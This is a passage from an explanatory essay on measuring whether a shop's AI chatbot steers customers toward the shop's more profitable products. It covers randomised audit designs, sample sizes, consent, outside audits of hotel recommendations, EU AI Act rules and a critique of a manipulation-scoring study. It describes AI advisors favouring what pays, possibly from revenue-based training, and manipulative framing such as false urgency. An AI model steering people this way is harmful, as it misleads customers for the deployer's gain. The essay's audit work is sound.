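The shop should randomise only between options that a well-informed customer could reasonably choose. The own-brand machine is cheaper to buy and the outside brand is cheaper to run, so this pair qualifies. It would not qualify if the own-brand machine often leaked. People who earn nothing from the sale should decide which pairs qualify, since a sales team has a reason to approve almost any pair.

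Next, the shop records what the chatbot favors by default. It runs the unchanged chatbot on a few hundred past questions, several times each, and notes which machine it recommends, which it mentions first and what it leaves out. If the chatbot recommends the shop's own brand in 80% of the runs, the shop knows which recommendation to examine, but not yet whether customers follow it. The shop has to repeat this step whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

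### Randomising the lean

Most customers keep the ordinary chatbot, and the software randomly assigns the rest to one of three other versions. One starts with the deployer's own brand and stresses its advantages, another does the same for the outside brand, and a neutral version describes both machines at equal length, in random order, without recommending either. Every version must state the same prices, running costs and known faults, so only the order and emphasis differ.

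The shop must also save what each customer saw. For example, researchers can't use KuaiRand, a dataset from a video platform, to work out how much a video's position in a recommendation list mattered. According to *When Category Means Move* (2026), the platform sometimes replaced one video in a list with a random one from a pool of 7,583, but the data don't include the probability of a replacement, its position in the list or the video that was removed.

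The last step is to link the advice to what customers did. In this example, the shop counts everyone who asked the chatbot to compare the two machines.

| Version | Bought the own brand | Bought the outside brand | Bought neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Favours the own brand | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| Favours the outside brand | 16% | 25% | 59% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 24% | 17% | 59% |

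The flip rate for the own brand is 26 − 16 = 10 points, so the chatbot can influence what people buy. Compared with the neutral version, the ordinary chatbot raises own-brand sales by 4 points and lowers sales of the outside brand by 3. This earns the shop 0.04 × £90 − 0.03 × £50 = £2.10 more per customer.

The table has to include customers who bought nothing. Suppose that with the neutral version, 20% of customers bought the own brand and 20% bought the outside brand. A pushier version sold the own brand to the same 20%, but drove away half of those who would have bought the outside brand. The own brand's share among buyers would rise from 50% to 67%, even though its sales hadn't changed.

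To judge whether the advice was good, the shop should also record returns, repairs and complaints for each version over the following months. If customers of the ordinary chatbot return more own-brand machines than customers of the neutral one, the extra £2.10 probably came partly at their expense.

### Testing whether the advisor favours what pays

A shift towards the option that earns the shop more doesn't prove that the earnings caused it. The chatbot may recommend the shop's own brand because most customers who write to it want a cheap machine. The shop can check this by comparing many pairs of products, including pairs in which the outside brand earns it more.

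| Pairs of products | Average shift towards the own brand, ordinary chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Own brand pays more | +4 points |
| Both pay the same | +1 point |
| Outside brand pays more | −3 points |

In this example, the direction of the chatbot's influence depends on the margins. If the shift had been 4 points in every row, the chatbot would favour the deployer's own brand for some other reason, such as more detailed product descriptions. That could still be a problem for customers, but lower margins wouldn't fix it.

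More profitable products may also differ in quality, so the comparison can still mislead. A cleaner test keeps the products the same and randomly swaps the profit figures given to the chatbot. If its recommendations change, the figures caused the change. This test needs no customers, but it fails if the chatbot is never given the figures and instead learned to favour profitable products during training, for example because its developers rewarded it for revenue. In that case, the shop would have to compare the chatbot with a version trained without that reward.

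### How many customers the audit needs

The number of people an audit needs depends mostly on the smallest shift it should be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares to tell apart, the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A result counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that level in 80% of trials, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, 2.8 in total. For a shift from 50% to 52%, the formula gives

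n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

| Shift from 50% | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 5 points | about 1,560 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the shift. Including people who never use the chatbot therefore means the audit needs a larger sample. If only half of the customers who get access open it, a 2-point shift among users becomes a 1-point shift among everyone with access, and the audit needs four times as many people.

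The two groups can differ in size. A deployer can detect a 2-point shift with about 5,200 people on the neutral version if 98,000 use the ordinary one. Even with an unlimited number of people using the ordinary version, the neutral group would need about 4,900.

Comparing two shifts takes more people than measuring one. To find out whether the chatbot moves customers 2 percentage points further when the shop's own brand earns it more, the shop needs four groups of about 19,600 customers each. For each kind of pair, one group uses the ordinary chatbot and the other uses the neutral version. Small shops can't do this, but they could pool their data with other shops that use the same chatbot, or test only for larger shifts.

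Even with 9,800 people per group and a measured difference of zero, the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +1.4 points. The shop should therefore decide in advance the largest shift it would accept, then check whether the whole interval lies below that limit.

### Repeat customers and repeated tests

The software should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to one version of the chatbot. A customer who sees the neutral version on Monday and the version that favours the shop's own brand on Tuesday belongs to neither group. In the Utah trial, people likewise stayed in the same group for all their arrests. Keeping customers in the same group long term also lets the shop measure whether the chatbot's influence grows as they get used to it.

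As in the farm trial, the audit has to allow for several decisions by the same person. If each customer makes m decisions and any two of them have a correlation of r, the number of decisions the audit needs rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

If each customer makes four decisions and the correlation between them is 0.3, each group needs 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 18,600 instead of 9,800, from roughly 4,700 customers. Both bail studies avoided the problem by analysing only each person's first arrest, so they can't show what happened after repeated assessments.

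Advice given to one group can also influence decisions in the other. The Wisconsin judge saw the assessment in only some cases but could have applied its logic to the others, which would make the measured effect too small. Imai and colleagues assumed that cases didn't affect one another, and their check supported this assumption. The shop can have a similar problem if customers share an account or ask each other for advice.

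Testing many products produces false alarms, just as recording many outcomes does. If the shop tests 20 pairs, it can divide the 5% threshold by 20, but then each group needs about 18,700 people to detect a 2-point shift. The shop needs fewer people if it names one main outcome before the audit starts, such as the average shift towards the better-paid option across all pairs, and treats results for individual pairs as findings to test in the next audit. It also has to fix the end date in advance, because checking the results every morning and stopping when they suit it raises the false-alarm rate above 5%.

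### Consent and the cost of neutral advice

Unlike paid participants, customers shopping for a washing machine won't know they are in a study unless the shop tells them. The shop could tell everyone that it tests different versions of its chatbot and let them opt out, without revealing which brand a version favours. Customers have to decide before the software assigns them to a group, because if they could leave afterwards, more people might leave the pushier version and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Once the audit ends, the shop can explain what it tested. Harvard's ethics board approved the Wisconsin trial, and a shop could also ask an independent board to review its plan.

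An audit of defensible options poses little risk to customers, since the shop already tries to persuade them. The neutral version is more concerning when the ordinary advice is good. If a benefits chatbot's clear recommendations raise the share of eligible people who claim from 50% to 60%, about 520 people in a neutral group of 5,200 eligible people would miss out on money they would otherwise have claimed. The audit therefore shouldn't withhold the recommendation to claim, but it could randomise which of two suitable application routes the chatbot mentions first.

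The bail trials withheld an assessment from judges in some cases, when nobody knew its value. The Utah result implies that about 270 more people in those cases would have avoided cash bail or detention if their judges had seen it. Whether that harmed them depends on what they would have done after release. But an audit can clearly have serious consequences for people in its neutral group, so that group should be no larger than the calculation requires, and someone independent should be able to end the audit early.

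### Auditing from outside

Consumer groups and researchers usually can't see a company's system prompts or chat logs. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing a shopping chatbot is difficult without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. Outsiders can still measure how strongly a chatbot favors certain products by changing the products it can choose from.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels. They randomised each hotel's guest rating, price, place in the list and other features, so the average difference in recommendations between hotels with and without a feature is that feature's effect. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points. Visible management replies to guest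 reviews made no detectable difference, although consultants advise hotels to reply.

Being listed first helped a hotel as much as a price cut of about $12 a night, although list position carries no information about the hotel. In one model, this advantage was about ten times the average. The models' stated reasons for their choices didn't mention position, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed its effect.

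This kind of audit costs little because it needs no travellers, but it measures only what the models recommend. To estimate the effect on bookings, an auditor also needs a trial with people that measures how much a recommendation raises the chance of a booking. If listing a hotel first raises its chance of being recommended by 5 percentage points, and a recommendation raises the chance that someone books it by 30 points, then listing it first raises the chance of a booking by about 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. This estimate assumes that people follow recommendations caused by list position as readily as any others.

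Personalised advisors are harder to test because they respond to a user's history. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that an outsider can't rerun the platform's algorithm with one input changed and has to watch what real accounts receive. The auditor can open matched accounts that behave the same way but differ in a detail such as stated age. If the accounts get different content, the platform is responding to the stated age. Comparing real users of different ages wouldn't show this, because they also behave differently.

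Outsiders can measure influence directly by recruiting people and paying for their purchases. They would randomly assign half to use the shop's chatbot and half to use only its product pages. Comparing the two groups' purchases gives the average effect of the chatbot as a whole, but doesn't isolate the effect of its bias towards one brand, since outsiders can't make it favour the other. Both groups should shop during the same weeks, because the company may change prices or the model without telling anyone.

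### What the rules require

No rule discussed here requires a shop to run such an audit. The closest is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans the use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this also leads a person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

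Article 5's condition about the decision compares Y(1) with Y(0), so a trial with a control arm would be good evidence for it. But Article 5 doesn't require a trial, and its other conditions exclude most of what the shop's audit would find. A 4-point shift towards a decent washing machine is measurable influence but hard to call significant harm, and honest emphasis may not count as a manipulative technique.

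The harm condition is also hard to test. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they measured small losses as an indicator of larger ones. They add that small harms to many people can amount to a large harm to society, which a threshold for individual harm may miss.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports no formal enforcement of any of the Act's bans up to April 2026, when national authorities couldn't yet issue fines. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

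The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, left the ban on manipulation in place. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), it also added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the law postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, but not ordinary shopping chatbots.

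The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and addresses the companies that develop large models, not the businesses that use them. It treats harmful manipulation as a risk developers should assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like Article 5, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Assessing those outcomes seems to require evidence from people, but developers can choose among several evaluation methods, of which a trial is only one.

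Some developers go further under their own rules. Google reported measured effects on people in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods and fuller results. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related risks in public documents about their models, but such documents may mention a risk without reporting a trial.

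| Rule | Who it applies to | Does it ask for measured effects on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Anyone who sells or uses a banned system in the EU | It defines the ban partly by effects but doesn't require a trial |
| Code of practice | Developers of large models who sign it | Trials are one option among several |
| Google's framework | Google's own models | Google has published effects measured in trials |

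Even a good trial by the developer reveals little about a particular shop's chatbot. Google tested how far its model can shift people's decisions when it has a covert goal, but the shop adds its own instructions, products and profit margins, which may bias the chatbot's advice in ways the developer never tested.

### Scores for behavioural vulnerability

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, propose that safety audits should score how people react to an AI's answers as well as what the answers contain. In their study, 120 people each completed twelve tasks. Some of the AI's responses used manipulative framing, such as an appeal to experts, false urgency or claims that most people agree, while others presented similar content neutrally. The order of the conditions varied between participants, and the software recorded whether participants followed each suggestion.

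Comparing responses with similar content but different framing is a good way to detect steering that truthfulness checks miss. The scores are less useful. The main one, the Behavioral Vulnerability Index, combines three measures:

index = a × compliance + b × (1 − trust score) + c × emotional reaction

The index averaged 0.22 for neutral responses and 0.58 for appeals to authority. But Asif and colleagues don't state the weights a, b and c or report compliance separately, so we can't tell from these averages how many decisions changed. With equal weights, an advisor that scored 0.6 on compliance and 0.2 and 0.1 on the other two parts would have an index of 0.3. An advisor that scored 0.2 on compliance and 0.4 and 0.3 on the other parts would have the same index, although people would follow it only a third as often. The index also rises when people follow a suggestion, whether it is good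 or bad.

A second score is meant to measure how much people's vulnerability depends on the context. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in behaviour to the standard deviation of the changes, and lower values are supposed to be better. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an average change of 0.02 gives a score of 0.8 and an average change of 0.09 gives 0.1. The advisor that moves people further therefore gets the better score, and one that doesn't move them on average gets the worst score, 1.

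Asif and colleagues scored influence between participants using the weights of a model they fitted to the data. Participants read excerpts from other people's decisions, but they report no randomised comparison with people who read none, so the score may reflect how the model works more than how influence spreads.

The study also followed participants for a week and reports how much of the effect persisted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.61 for appeals to authority, but 0.32 for neutral responses, which contained no manipulation that could persist. Every participant saw both manipulative and neutral responses, so it is hard to attribute what they did a week later to any one response.

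Some of the reported statistics don't agree with each other. The test of the main index, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies an effect size (partial eta squared) of

4 × 28.41 / (4 × 28.41 + 476) = 0.19

but the paper gives 0.41. It also gives the correlation between the intensity of the manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The difference between manipulative and neutral responses may well be real, since even the smaller effect size is substantial, but a company couldn't safely use these scores to decide whether its advisor is acceptable. The study's raw records of whether people followed each suggestion would be more useful for that, particularly if Asif and colleagues reported them separately for good and bad suggestions.
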